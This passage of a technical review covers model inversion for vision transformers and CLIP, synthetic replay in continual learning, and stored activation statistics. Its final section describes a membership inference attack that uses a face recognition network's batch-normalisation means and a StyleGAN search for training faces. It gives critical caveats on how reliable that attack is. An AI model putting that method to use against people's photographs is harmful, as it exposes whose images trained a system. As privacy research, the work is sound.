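PSAQ-ViT adjusts an image's pixels to raise the entropy of the density of similarities between patches, totalled over all layers. It also uses a class loss and a smoothness penalty. Suppose an image has two dog patches and two grass patches. Of the six pairs, the two matching ones have a similarity of perhaps 0.9 and the four mixed ones perhaps 0.2, so the density has two peaks. Four noise patches might give six similarities near 0.9, so the density has one narrow peak and a lower entropy.

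Almost any photograph with a distinct foreground would satisfy the entropy term. Unlike a running mean, the term contains no measurement of a particular dataset, so anything specific to the training set must come from the class loss and the network's weights.

Li and colleagues used 32 synthetic images to choose the activation ranges for 8-bit versions of seven transformers. These are the ImageNet accuracies for four of them (DeiT and Swin are variants of the vision transformer):

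| Model | Before quantisation | Noise | Real images | PSAQ-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.21% | 10.55% | 71.27% | 71.56% |
| DeiT-Base | 81.85% | 14.72% | 78.61% | 79.10% |
| Swin-T | 81.35% | 0.62% | 74.22% | 75.35% |
| ViT-B | 84.53% | 31.63% | 36.65% | 37.36% |

The synthetic images did slightly better than real ones on all seven models, which Li and colleagues attribute to fewer extreme activations. The test therefore cannot be measuring how closely synthetic images resemble real ones. *PSAQ-ViT V2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) later extended the approach to object detection and to segmentation, which labels every pixel.

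The contribution of the patch-similarity term is less clear. When Li, Ma and colleagues removed it, DeiT-Base's accuracy fell from 79.10% to 67.95%. But in *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached 78.58% on the same model with only a class loss and a smoothness penalty, compared with 78.93% in their own run of PSAQ-ViT. They optimised for 4,000 steps at a high learning rate, which may explain why they did so much better without the term. If so, thorough optimisation makes the term almost unnecessary.

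### Optimising fewer patches

Inverting a large transformer is slow. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) reports that dense inversion, which optimises every patch throughout, takes about an hour to make 128 images from DeiT-Base on an A6000 graphics processor.

Much of that work has little effect on the class loss. Hu and colleagues found that foreground patches could lower it from 10.78 to 0.12, while background patches lowered it only to 10.69. Their method, Sparse Model Inversion, therefore drops background patches early. It estimates how much each patch contributes from the class token's attention weights in the last layer. The class token is an extra token that gathers information from the others, and the classifier reads its final state. After 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps, the method discards the 30% of remaining patches with the lowest weights. This leaves 137, 96, 67 and then 47 of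 the original 196 patches, and the last 3,700 steps process only those 47.

On an RTX 3090, this raised the speed for DeiT-Base by a factor of 3.79, from 1.19 to 4.51 steps per second, and for DeiT-Tiny by a factor of 2.57. Accuracy after 8-bit quantisation rose from 78.58% to 79.63% for DeiT-Base and fell from 70.27% to 70.13% for DeiT-Tiny.

Hu and colleagues also used the images for distillation between networks of the same size. On CIFAR-10, the DeiT-Tiny student reached 90.1% with sparse images and 69.5% with dense ones, compared with 90.2% for its teacher. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of image gave nearly equal results. These students had a large advantage over those in Yin and colleagues' experiments, because they had been pretrained on real ImageNet photographs and only their final layer was trained on the synthetic images.

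Heo and Choi tested whether the choice of patches matters. They kept the patches with the most attention, those with the least, a random selection or the top of the image, and fine-tuned a DeiT-Base student on 32 CIFAR-10 images of each kind. Accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.8% with all four. Patches that were blank at first developed recognisable content if the optimisation continued. In one example, parts of a bee appeared in whichever patches remained. The position of an object in a synthesised image is therefore poor evidence of where it appeared in the training images.

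Patch Rebirth uses this effect. Its four-part version produces four sparse images in one run. It optimises all 196 patches for 1,000 steps, then saves the 49 with the most attention as a finished sparse image. It continues with the other 147 and saves another 49 after 2,000 steps, 49 more after 3,000 and the last 49 after 4,000. On average, 122.5 patches are active at each step, or about 31 per finished image, compared with 196 for dense inversion.

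Heo and Choi compared the three methods using a DeiT-Base teacher with 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| | Dense | Sparse Model Inversion | Patch Rebirth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 1.10 | 3.92 | 6.40 |
| DeiT-Base student | 79.8% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-Small student | 67.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny student | 54.9% | 24.3% | 43.3% |

A seven-part version ran at 11.81 steps per second, more than ten times as fast as dense inversion, but the DeiT-Tiny student then reached only 21.3%. Sparse images did worse than dense ones for all three students, whereas Hu and colleagues found them equal or better in most of their tests. One difference is that Heo and Choi fine-tuned their students instead of training only the last layer.

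A student trained on synthetic pictures of aeroplanes alone classified 93.8% of test images correctly across all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The student had already learned general features from ImageNet, and the teacher gives every picture a probability for each class, so even its output for an aeroplane carries some information about how it recognises cats and ships. A student's accuracy is therefore even weaker evidence of resemblance here than it was for convolutional networks.

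The pictures in *Patch Rebirth* are not a good guide either, because Heo and Choi used batch normalisation from a convolutional network to make them, following a gradient-inversion method called GradViT. Part of what makes the pictures look natural therefore did not come from the transformer. Hu and colleagues argue that their own images do not accurately reproduce the originals because the researchers were not aiming for high image quality, but this argument rests on their aim rather than on a measurement.

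### What inverting CLIP has revealed

OpenAI's CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and captions similar encodings. The company has not released those images, so outsiders have used inversion to learn about them.

In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the image's encoding was close to that of a written prompt. They worked mostly with a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, using augmentations and a smoothness penalty but no stored statistics. The results often matched the prompt well, and the names of celebrities produced faces the researchers could recognise. CLIP had therefore learned what these people look like, presumably from many photographs, but a recognisable face is not a copy of any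 one of them. The same method produced an image of a panda mixing chemicals in a laboratory, which is unlikely to be in the training set.

Some harmless prompts, including celebrity names, produced sexual images. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of nine names and counted how many an automatic filter flagged as explicit. They repeated this with two open versions of CLIP that have the same architecture but different training data. The averages per 100 images are:

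| Training data | Five female celebrities | Four male celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-2B | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| LAION-400M | 36.8 | 11.0 |

An earlier audit found explicit images in LAION-400M, so the inverted images agree with direct inspection of that dataset. They are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's dataset. The filter may also make mistakes on synthetic images, although that would not easily explain such large differences between models.

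The images also reflected stereotypes. For "a successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 images as showing a man. For a nurse in a children's ward, it classified all 100 as showing a woman. The second model may share the first one's biases, but when a prompt specified a gender, its classifications almost always matched. All these findings concern the training set as a whole. Kazemi and colleagues add that what CLIP produces under inversion may not appear when the model is used normally.

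Some versions of CLIP use a convolutional image encoder and do have running statistics. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-Vocabulary Customization from CLIP via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* that distillation methods based on these statistics fail on CLIP. They report in their conference slides that the statistics tend to encode facial features, because pictures from the web often contain people even when the captions do not mention them. The statistics reflected the content of the training set but were of little use for synthesising other subjects. Wei and colleagues matched images to text instead.

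### The same transformer with and without statistics

He, Chu and colleagues passed the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through ViT-S and recorded the mean and variance of the inputs to each of its 25 layer-normalisation layers. They then compared CMI with and without a penalty for departing from these values, leaving its generator unchanged. Matching the statistics improved the student's accuracy and brought the synthetic images' features closer to those of real images. Most of the benefit came from the deepest block, as with a convolutional teacher, and the pattern was the same on ImageNet-100.

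The statistics therefore contain useful information that CMI did not extract from the weights by itself. Neither measure shows whether the synthetic images came closer to particular training images.

How much stored statistics can add also depends on how well a method works without them. Without any stored statistics, UniDFKD brought the ViT-T student to 93.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.0% for real images. The student still reached 92.7% when He, Chu and colleagues removed UniDFKD's written class descriptions. By this measure, stored statistics could add almost nothing on CIFAR-10. They could add more on ImageNet-100, where the student reached 71.2% with UniDFKD and 83.2% with real images.

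## Storing layer-input statistics for transformers

He, Chu and colleagues recorded a transformer's statistics to test whether they would help distillation. Stored statistics are also useful in continual learning, where new classes arrive in a series of tasks. A model trained only on the newest classes soon stops recognising the old ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some saved photographs of the old classes into later training. Data-free methods replay synthetic images of those classes instead.

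In *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for CLIP's vision transformer. After each task, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the input to every transformer block on the real images, then stores them to guide later synthesis.

### Why synthetic replay failed at first

Yin and colleagues suspected that DeepInversion did poorly when they split one dataset into groups of classes because the old and new classes were too similar. In *Always Be Dreaming*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found a more specific cause. They trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and then on ten others, while replaying synthetic images of the first ten. In the network's final features, real images of the old classes were then closer to real images of the new classes than to synthetic images of their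 own classes.

During the second task, every image of an old class was synthetic and every image of a new class was real, so the network could distinguish old classes from new ones by whether the image was synthetic. When tested on real photographs of the old classes, it assigned them to the new classes. Although the synthesis had matched the running statistics, the images still differed from the real training photographs in a way that the network could learn.

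Smith and colleagues' method, ABD, computes the classification loss only on new images and new classes, so separating real images from synthetic ones does less to reduce the loss. It preserves older features through distillation and fine-tunes the final classification layer separately. It also trains a generator once per task instead of optimising each image from noise.

In *R-DFCIL*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) kept ABD's image synthesis but changed the training. Their method penalises every change in the model's outputs on synthetic images of old classes. For images of new classes, it preserves only the angles between the features of three images at a time, which leaves the network freer to learn. They also observed that a synthetic image of a fish may contain many features of a bird, which could blur the boundary between the two classes.

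### What Tong and colleagues store

ABD and R-DFCIL take their targets from batch-normalisation layers, which CLIP's transformer lacks. Tong and colleagues' main transformer, ViT-B/16, has 12 blocks and processes 197 tokens (196 patches and the class token), each with 768 entries. Tong and colleagues state that the stored means and standard deviations contain no identifiable information about the original data, but they did not test this.

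The method keeps one record for all tasks and updates it with a moving average, but Tong and colleagues do not give its weights. In *Stop Marginalizing My Dreams* (2026), Krukowski, Tabor and colleagues built a method called REMIX on the same pipeline. It combines the covariances of successive tasks in proportion to their numbers of classes, so three tasks with the same number of classes would each count for a third.

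Averaging statistics across tasks can understate the spread. Suppose a channel has mean 0 in the first task and mean 2 in the second, with standard deviation 1 in both. The two sets together have mean 1 and variance 2, half of which comes from the difference between the tasks. Averaging the means and the standard deviations gives mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the record would describe images more alike than the real ones.

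The method also stores class-wise feature statistics, the mean and spread of the final features for each class. Many different features can produce the same label, so an image can receive a high score for "orchid" while its features lie far from those of any real orchid. To avoid this, the method draws a feature vector from the class's stored distribution and synthesises an image with those features.

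A mean and a spread describe only a simple cloud of features. Tong and colleagues therefore train a small contrastive network for each class, using the features of its real images. Training minimises

log E[exp(cos(f(oᵢ), f(oⱼ)))]

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the features of two images, f is the contrastive network and cos is the cosine similarity of its outputs. The average E runs over the other images oⱼ. The loss falls when the outputs point in different directions, so training spreads the real features over a sphere as evenly as possible. To choose features for synthesis, the method draws many candidates from the class's stored distribution. It then repeatedly adds those whose outputs are least similar to the ones already chosen, which makes the replayed examples more varied.

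### The loss for one block

Write o₀ for the input, oₗ for the output of block l, and y for the class. Ideally, the synthetic examples would have the same joint distribution of inputs and block outputs as real images of class y. Tong and colleagues express the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(pₛ(o₁₂, …, o₀ | y) ‖ pᵣ(o₁₂, …, o₀ | y))

Here pₛ is the synthetic distribution and pᵣ is the real one. Nobody can compute this directly, because each block's output has more than 150,000 entries, so the derivation replaces it with a small problem for each block.

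The chain rule comes first. For any two quantities a and b, the divergence between joint distributions splits into two parts:

KL(pₛ(a, b) ‖ pᵣ(a, b)) = KL(pₛ(a) ‖ pᵣ(a)) + E[KL(pₛ(b | a) ‖ pᵣ(b | a))]

Applying this from the top of the network down gives one term for the last output and one for each block. The term for block l compares pₛ(oₗ₋₁ | oₗ) with pᵣ(oₗ₋₁ | oₗ), the distributions of inputs that lead to a given output. This step assumes that once oₗ is known, the later outputs and the label give no further information about oₗ₋₁. That is exactly true of the later outputs, which the network computes from oₗ, but only approximately true of the label, because images of two classes can produce the same oₗ.

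Next, Bayes' rule rewrites the real distribution:

pᵣ(oₗ₋₁ | oₗ) = pᵣ(oₗ | oₗ₋₁) × pᵣ(oₗ₋₁) / pᵣ(oₗ)

The block's term then separates into three parts. The first measures how far the synthetic inputs are from the real inputs in general. The second measures how well the block turns the synthetic inputs into the required output, and Tong and colleagues approximate it with a mean squared error. The third depends only on the real data, so it doesn't affect the optimisation.

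For the first piece, Tong and colleagues treat both sets of inputs as Gaussian. This leaves a loss that a program can compute:

loss for block l = KL(N(μ̂, σ̂²) ‖ N(μ, σ²)) + mean squared error between blockₗ(ôₗ₋₁) and the target oₗ

The stored mean and standard deviation are μ and σ, and those of the synthetic batch are μ̂ and σ̂. In practice, each of the two terms has a weight.

### The divergence between two Gaussians

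For one channel, the divergence has a closed form:

KL(N(μ̂, σ̂²) ‖ N(μ, σ²)) = ln(σ/σ̂) + (σ̂² + (μ̂ − μ)²) / (2σ²) − ½

Suppose the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored standard deviation is 2, while the synthetic batch has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm is ln 2 = 0.693 and the fraction is (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25, so the divergence is 0.693 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.443. Correcting only the mean would reduce it to 0.318, and correcting only the standard deviation would reduce it to 0.125.

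DeepInversion measures errors in the units of the activations, whereas the Gaussian divergence measures them relative to each channel's stored standard deviation. An error of 0.3 in the mean adds 4.5 to the divergence if that standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.005 if it is 3. Channels that hardly vary across real images therefore impose the tightest constraints.

Tong and colleagues say that they follow ABD here, but the two papers write the distributions in opposite orders, and the divergence is not symmetric. With the same stored values as above, the two orders give:

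| Synthetic batch | Synthetic distribution first (Tong and colleagues) | Stored distribution first (Smith and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.5, standard deviation 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 4 | 0.807 | 0.318 |

ABD's order penalises a batch more heavily for too little variation than for too much, and Tong and colleagues' order does the reverse. Both penalties reach zero at the same point, so the difference matters only while the match is imperfect.

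Like the statistic-matching loss in DeepInversion, this divergence ignores correlations between channels. REMIX includes them by adding three numbers per channel. The first is the channel's position a on a line, and REMIX assumes that the correlation between channels i and j falls with distance, as exp(−|aᵢ − aⱼ|). The other two are learned values that set how strongly the channel shares in this correlation and how much independent noise it has. In a ViT-B/16, Krukowski and colleagues found that the simpler version without correlations fitted the features better in blocks 0 to 4, but including correlations improved the fit from about block 5 onwards, where self-attention has combined information from many patches.

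### From the last block to the first

To make a replay example of an old class, Tong and colleagues work backwards through the network:

1. They choose a target feature vector for the class with the contrastive network.
2. They fill the input of the last block with random numbers and adjust it until the block's output matches the target. The divergence term keeps the inputs close to the stored mean and standard deviation.
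3. The adjusted input becomes the target output for the block below. They repeat the procedure down to the first block.
4. They pass the result through the whole network and refine it against the original target feature.

Tong and colleagues call the block-by-block part Per-layer Model Inversion. It is faster because the loss for a single block changes more smoothly than the loss for the whole network, so the optimisation needs fewer steps, and each step passes through one block instead of twelve. But inverting each block leaves a small error, and these errors accumulate from one block to the next.

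The final refinement corrects earlier errors. The intermediate blocks no longer have separate targets, since their inputs are all computed from the input example. The loss keeps the divergence term for every block, the term for matching the target feature, and a smoothness penalty. Without the smoothness penalty, this is essentially ABD's loss with a target feature in place of a class label.

In the CLIP experiments, Tong and colleagues synthesise the output of the network's first convolution instead of an image, and feed it straight into the transformer blocks. They do this because inverting that convolution, which turns each 16 × 16 patch into a token, greatly reduced accuracy. They attribute the problem to information that the layer discards. A colour patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values and its token has 768 entries, so the layer doesn't reduce the number of values, though it may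 still give different patches almost the same token.

The accuracy figures for CLIP therefore measure how useful the synthetic tokens are for training, not how realistic a picture made from the stored statistics would be. Tong and colleagues show generated pictures with recognisable features of their classes, but they did not compare these with individual training images.

### Results with CLIP

Tong and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R (200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings and cartoons) and CUB-200 (200 bird species). They split each dataset into ten tasks and replayed five synthetic examples per old class.

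They added replay to three existing ways of adapting CLIP. VPT adds learnable tokens to the image encoder. CODA-Prompt does the same and extends the tokens after each task. MoE-Adapter inserts small trainable modules into both the image and text encoders. The table gives accuracy over all classes after the last task:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 66.25% | 77.25% | 53.52% |
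| VPT | 74.34% | 79.67% | 55.51% |
| VPT with synthetic replay | 76.91% | 80.97% | 57.04% |
| CODA-Prompt | 75.80% | 74.37% | 61.83% |
| CODA-Prompt with synthetic replay | 76.23% | 76.93% | 64.63% |
| MoE-Adapter | 79.40% | 82.00% | 61.07% |
| MoE-Adapter with synthetic replay | 81.06% | 83.03% | 67.26% |
| PROOF, which stores real images | 79.32% | 80.16% | 79.69% |

Replay improved all nine results, by 0.43 to 6.19 percentage points. The gains averaged 0.62 to 5.64 points over all stages of training. With a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, replay raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R by 0.42 to 1.65 points.

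Real images remained much better for birds, where PROOF led by more than 12 points. Species often differ in small details, which a few synthetic examples may not preserve. On the other two datasets, MoE-Adapter without replay did slightly better than PROOF, so beating PROOF there is weak evidence that synthetic examples can replace real ones.

The gains for MoE-Adapter may not all come from the examples. Tong and colleagues also added two losses for its text encoder, one of which needs no images. A series of tests on CIFAR-100 shows more clearly what matters in the synthesis:

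| Replay for MoE-Adapter | Whole-model steps | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.40% |
| Synthesis from random noise | 3,400 | 79.57% |
| The same with contrastive selection | 3,400 | 80.53% |
| Block by block, then whole model | 600 | 80.40% |
| The same with contrastive selection | 600 | 81.06% |

Starting with 200 steps of block-wise optimisation raised accuracy and cut the number of whole-model steps from 3,400 to 600. On an RTX 3090, the time per example fell from 23.15 to 7.42 seconds. Sparse Model Inversion, which drops background patches, took 13.35 seconds and reached 80.46% accuracy. With 800 steps each, the accuracies were 80.09% for whole-model synthesis, 80.31% for Sparse Model Inversion and 81.06% for Tong and colleagues' method. These accuracy differences are small, so the time saving is the firmer result.

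Replay can also reduce accuracy. When Tong and colleagues synthesised examples to match class labels instead of target features, final accuracy dropped to 77.84%, below the result with no replay. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which the model had never trained on, was also lower, at 54.89% compared with 57.17%. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that a classifier can assign examples to the intended class even when their features are wrong.

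In a further experiment, Tong and colleagues synthesised examples for classes whose training images they had withheld. They computed the rotation that turns CLIP's text features for a known class into those for a new class, and applied it to image features of the known class. Training on ten such examples per new class improved accuracy on the new classes. CLIP's 400 million captioned training images probably included similar objects, but the layer-input statistics were computed from the earlier tasks, without any images of these classes. A recognisable synthetic example therefore does not show that its class contributed to the stored statistics.

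### Results with convolutional networks

Tong and colleagues also tested their method on a ResNet-32, using the network's own running statistics. They trained it from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives accuracy after all tasks:

| Dataset and number of tasks | DeepInversion | ABD | R-DFCIL | Tong and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
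| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 20.48% | 48.84% | 49.87% | 52.38% | 70.59% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 11.26% | 36.75% | 41.80% | 43.90% | 70.59% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 5.63% | 24.40% | 31.54% | 32.60% | 70.59% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5 tasks | – | 30.83% | 35.33% | 37.90% | 55.25% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | – | 23.17% | 29.05% | 32.43% | 55.25% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | – | 14.61% | 24.85% | 25.67% | 55.25% |

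A network that classified the latest task perfectly but forgot all earlier ones would score 20%, 10% and 5% on CIFAR-100. DeepInversion's results are within 1.3 points of these values, so its images preserved almost nothing of the old classes. ABD more than doubled DeepInversion's accuracy while still matching running statistics, which suggests that how a network trains on synthetic images can matter more than the statistics used to generate them.

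Tong and colleagues' method outperformed R-DFCIL by 0.82 to 3.38 points. Some of this gain could have come from an extra loss that fine-tunes the classification layer, but when they added the same loss to R-DFCIL on CIFAR-100, their method still led by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Newly stored layer-input statistics cannot explain that lead, because both methods used running statistics. The block-by-block start and the class-wise feature statistics are more likely causes.

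A network trained from scratch also changes its features as it learns, so class-wise statistics from an earlier task go out of date. Tong and colleagues recompute them after each task from synthetic images, so errors can build up over a long series of tasks. With CLIP, they do not update the statistics because they assume that a pretrained model's features hardly change.

### How much the stored statistics contribute

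Tong and colleagues vary the starting point, the choice of target features, the number of steps and the contrastive loss. No test in the paper or its appendices removes only the layer-input statistics from a transformer. The results therefore show that the complete method works, but not how much of the gain depends on the stored values.

For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, the method may depend far less on these statistics than DeepInversion depends on running statistics. Its loss gives the divergence a weight of 0.002 for these two datasets, compared with 1 for the match to the target. For CUB-200, the divergence has a weight of 0.2. The two terms have different scales, so a low weight doesn't prove a low influence.

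Krukowski and colleagues offer indirect evidence that better statistics matter little for replay with CLIP. With MoE-Adapter, adding correlations between channels raised final accuracy by only 0.31 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.43 points on CUB-200, while average accuracy on CUB-200 fell by 0.02. They chose the weight of the correlation term separately for each dataset, which could account for improvements of this size. The gains were larger with a ResNet-32, at 0.51 to 1.48 points.

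He, Chu and colleagues ran the clearest test so far. They added recorded statistics to an otherwise unchanged method and obtained a better student model. This result makes it likely that the statistics contribute something, but the size of the gain may not carry over to CLIP because they used a smaller transformer for distillation.

### One value per channel or one per position

Luo, Rui and colleagues (2026), in *InvCoSS*, store similar statistics for medical images. Their vision transformer learns without labels from text reports, chest X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and microscope images of tissue, one type after another. For images, the model learns to fill in the hidden 75% of each picture. After each image stage, they pass the whole dataset through the trained model once and record the mean and variance of the features in each block.

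The features of a batch form an array with three axes: B images, L positions and D channels. Luo and colleagues average over the images only, so every position keeps its own mean and variance in every channel. The alternative is to average over images and positions together, as batch normalisation does. This example uses two images, three positions and one channel:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
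|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Image B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean over images** | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Variance over images** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pooling all six values gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 5.33. Shuffling the positions within each image would not change either number. The separate values show that the feature is strong at position 1 and absent at position 2.

Keeping separate averages for each position matters more for X-rays than for ordinary photographs. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the averages tend to be similar across positions. In frontal chest X-rays, the spine and lungs are in nearly the same place every time. Luo and colleagues keep the positions separate to give synthetic images a coherent spatial structure.

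They also combine batches exactly. For two groups with N₁ and N₂ images, the combined variance is

σ² = (N₁σ₁² + N₂σ₂²) / (N₁ + N₂) + N₁N₂(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (N₁ + N₂)²

The second fraction accounts for the difference between the group means, which simply averaging the variances would ignore. In the earlier example of two equal tasks with means 0 and 2, it adds 1 and gives the correct variance of 2.

Every image has the same weight in this record. The X-ray dataset has 356,309 images, so one X-ray contributes less than 0.0003% of each mean. In a running mean with batches of 256, an image from the last batch can contribute up to 0.04%. An exact average over a large dataset is therefore less sensitive to any one image, even though the record is much longer.

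Luo and colleagues keep a separate record for each task instead of averaging across tasks. Averaging would make little sense for X-rays and tissue slides. But their algorithm matches each record using the latest version of the network, which has changed since the earlier tasks, so even the real X-rays might no longer produce exactly the stored values.

A generator produces the synthetic images. Its loss combines the statistics with the fill-in task, a smoothness penalty and a penalty on images with similar features. Luo and colleagues compared their method with MedCoSS, which replays 5% of the real images. Their method averaged 89.17 on the accuracy-type scores from nine medical tasks, compared with 89.03 for MedCoSS and 86.88 for the best method without replay. Both their method and MedCoSS kept real text reports, so the comparison is not completely data-free.

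Another test by Luo and colleagues is more informative about the images themselves. They trained new models on 10,000 synthetic X-rays alone, then adapted them to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. These models reached 92.27% accuracy, compared with 82.36% for a model with no earlier training and 95.55% for one first trained on real X-rays. The synthetic images thus contained much of what a model can learn from chest X-rays in general. This result depends on the network's weights as well as the stored statistics. Luo and colleagues call the statistics loss indispensable, but their ablation doesn't include a result without it.

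### The size of the record

For a ViT-B/16 with 12 blocks, pooling over positions gives 12 × 768 × 2 = 18,432 stored numbers. Keeping the 197 positions separate gives 12 × 197 × 768 × 2 = 3,631,104.

| Record | Numbers | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pooled over positions | 18,432 | 74 kilobytes |
| ResNet-50 running statistics | 53,120 | 212 kilobytes |
| Transformer, 197 separate positions | 3,631,104 | 14.5 megabytes |

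Tong and colleagues do not state which axes they pool over. Their description of the values as highly compressed fits the smaller record. Krukowski and colleagues, working from the same pipeline, record one mean and one variance per channel of each block's input. When they synthesise pictures from a ViT-B/16, they pool over both images and positions. Tong and colleagues therefore probably store 18,432 numbers, but another group's later implementation cannot prove that they do.

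Luo and colleagues explicitly use the larger form. For 224 × 224 colour images, each of their records would have about 3.6 million numbers if it covers all 12 blocks and the class token. That is about 24 times the number of pixel values in one image. They report that their storage is 7 to 590 times smaller than MedCoSS's store of real images, depending on the type of scan, but that store holds thousands of scans.

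Keeping separate means for each position can also reveal more about the training images. One block's means for the 196 patches contain 196 × 768 = 150,528 values, exactly as many as a 224 × 224 colour image has. If the model computed the tokens entering the first block from the patches by a reversible linear calculation, the average of those tokens would determine the average of the images. Anyone with the model and a record of those means could then recover the average training image exactly. That image would be a blur for varied photographs, but for chest X-rays it would show the typical outline of the ribs and lungs, though not those of any one patient. Means pooled over positions would give only an average patch.

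Layer-input statistics are also a small part of what Tong and colleagues store. Each contrastive network for CLIP has two layers of 512 units, so its second layer alone has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. With one network per class, 100 classes need more than 26 million weights, over a thousand times as many numbers as the pooled layer-input statistics. Each network learns directly from the features of real images from a single class.

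## Testing whether an image was in the training set

Someone who has a photograph could compare it with a network's stored statistics to find out whether the network trained on it, even though those statistics describe many images at once. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with faces in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers*. A positive result would mean that a company had used a particular person's picture.

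Developers train a face recognition network with a classification layer that predicts which person is in each photograph. They then remove that layer, because the finished system only has to compare faces. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and matches two photographs to the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. Membership inference usually relies on the loss on a photograph, which an outsider cannot compute without the classification layer, but the model file still contains the batch-normalisation running means.

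### Distance from the running means

Huang and colleagues pass a photograph through the network and stop just before a batch-normalisation layer. They average each channel over all positions and measure how far these averages lie from the running means:

dᵢ = (1/bᵢ) ‖v̄ᵢ − uᵢ‖₂²

Here v̄ᵢ holds the photograph's channel averages at layer i, uᵢ holds the running means, and bᵢ is the number of channels. For example, if a layer has running means 0.5 and −0.2 and a photograph has averages 0.9 and 0.1, the differences are 0.4 and 0.3 and the distance is (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125. A classifier with a single fully connected layer takes the distances from several layers and outputs the probability that the photograph was in the training set. A second version also passes a mirrored copy of the photograph through the network and averages the two sets of channel averages before computing the distance.

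In the first experiment, the attacker knew part of the training data and used it to train the classifier. The target was a 50-layer convolutional network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs from the internet. Huang and colleagues tested the attack on 60,000 members and 60,000 non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their baseline was ASSD, an earlier method that compares a photograph's features with those of known training images.

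| Share of training data known | ASSD | Mean distances | Mean and variance distances | Mean distances with mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 57.2% | 77.9% | 76.2% | 91.9% |
| 10% | 65.4% | 79.8% | 78.6% | 91.9% |

The running variances added nothing. Knowing a thousand times more of the training data raised the rate obtained from mean distances by only about three points.

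In the second experiment, the attacker has only similar photographs that the target did not train on (auxiliary data). The attacker trains a substitute network (a shadow model) on half of them, trains a classifier to tell members from non-members in that network, and then applies the classifier to the target. This time the photographs came from MS1M-ArcFace, which has 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 celebrities. ArcFace and CosFace are loss functions for training face recognition networks.

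| Target network | Mean distances | Mean distances with mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, ArcFace | 63.4% | 87.3% |
| 50 layers, CosFace | 62.6% | 82.9% |
| 101 layers, ArcFace | 71.2% | 85.0% |

These rates depend on half of the test photographs being members. Suppose instead that one photograph in 100 is a member and the test is right 87% of the time for both members and non-members. Among 10,000 photographs, it would flag 87 members and 1,287 non-members, so only about 6% of the flagged photographs would be members. Huang and colleagues do not report how many members the test finds when false alarms are rare, which someone making an accusation would need to know.

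### Searching for training faces with a generator

Huang and colleagues then used the membership score to look for people in the training set. They generated random faces with StyleGAN, a realistic image generator, and kept the 10% with the highest scores. They adjusted the generator's inputs to raise those scores further. The search cannot target a chosen person, because the score only measures how much a face resembles a member of the training set.

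To evaluate the results, they brought back the target's classification layer and let it assign each generated face to someone in the training set. A separate network trained on the same people then had to name the same person, either as its first choice or among its first five. The comparison is with PPA, an existing attack that uses the classification layer during the search:

| Search | First choice | First five |
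|---|---|---|
| PPA with the classification layer | 25.0% | 48.0% |
| PPA adapted to use the membership score | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| The adapted version before optimisation | 7.3% | 19.3% |

Optimising the membership score added 2.7 percentage points, so most of the 10% was there before the optimisation began. Both classifiers must assign every face, even a stranger's, to someone in the training set, and they sometimes assign it to the same person.

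Huang and colleagues also show generated faces beside similar training photographs. They searched the training data for the closest match to each generated face and kept the best tenth of the pairs. A realistic face is likely to have a lookalike in any collection this large. The study does not compare the generated faces with photographs of people the network never saw, so it does not demonstrate reconstruction.

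### Where the signal comes from

A single photograph barely changes an average over a large dataset, so a training photograph's contribution cannot bring the running mean noticeably closer to it. If training photographs are closer to the mean, it is more plausible that training changed how the network responds to them, or that they differed in kind from the photographs not used in training to begin with.

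The mirrored copy points towards the network's learned weights. The distance in this version can be split into three parts:

‖(v̄ + v̄′)/2 − u‖² = ½‖v̄ − u‖² + ½‖v̄′ − u‖² − ¼‖v̄ − v̄′‖²

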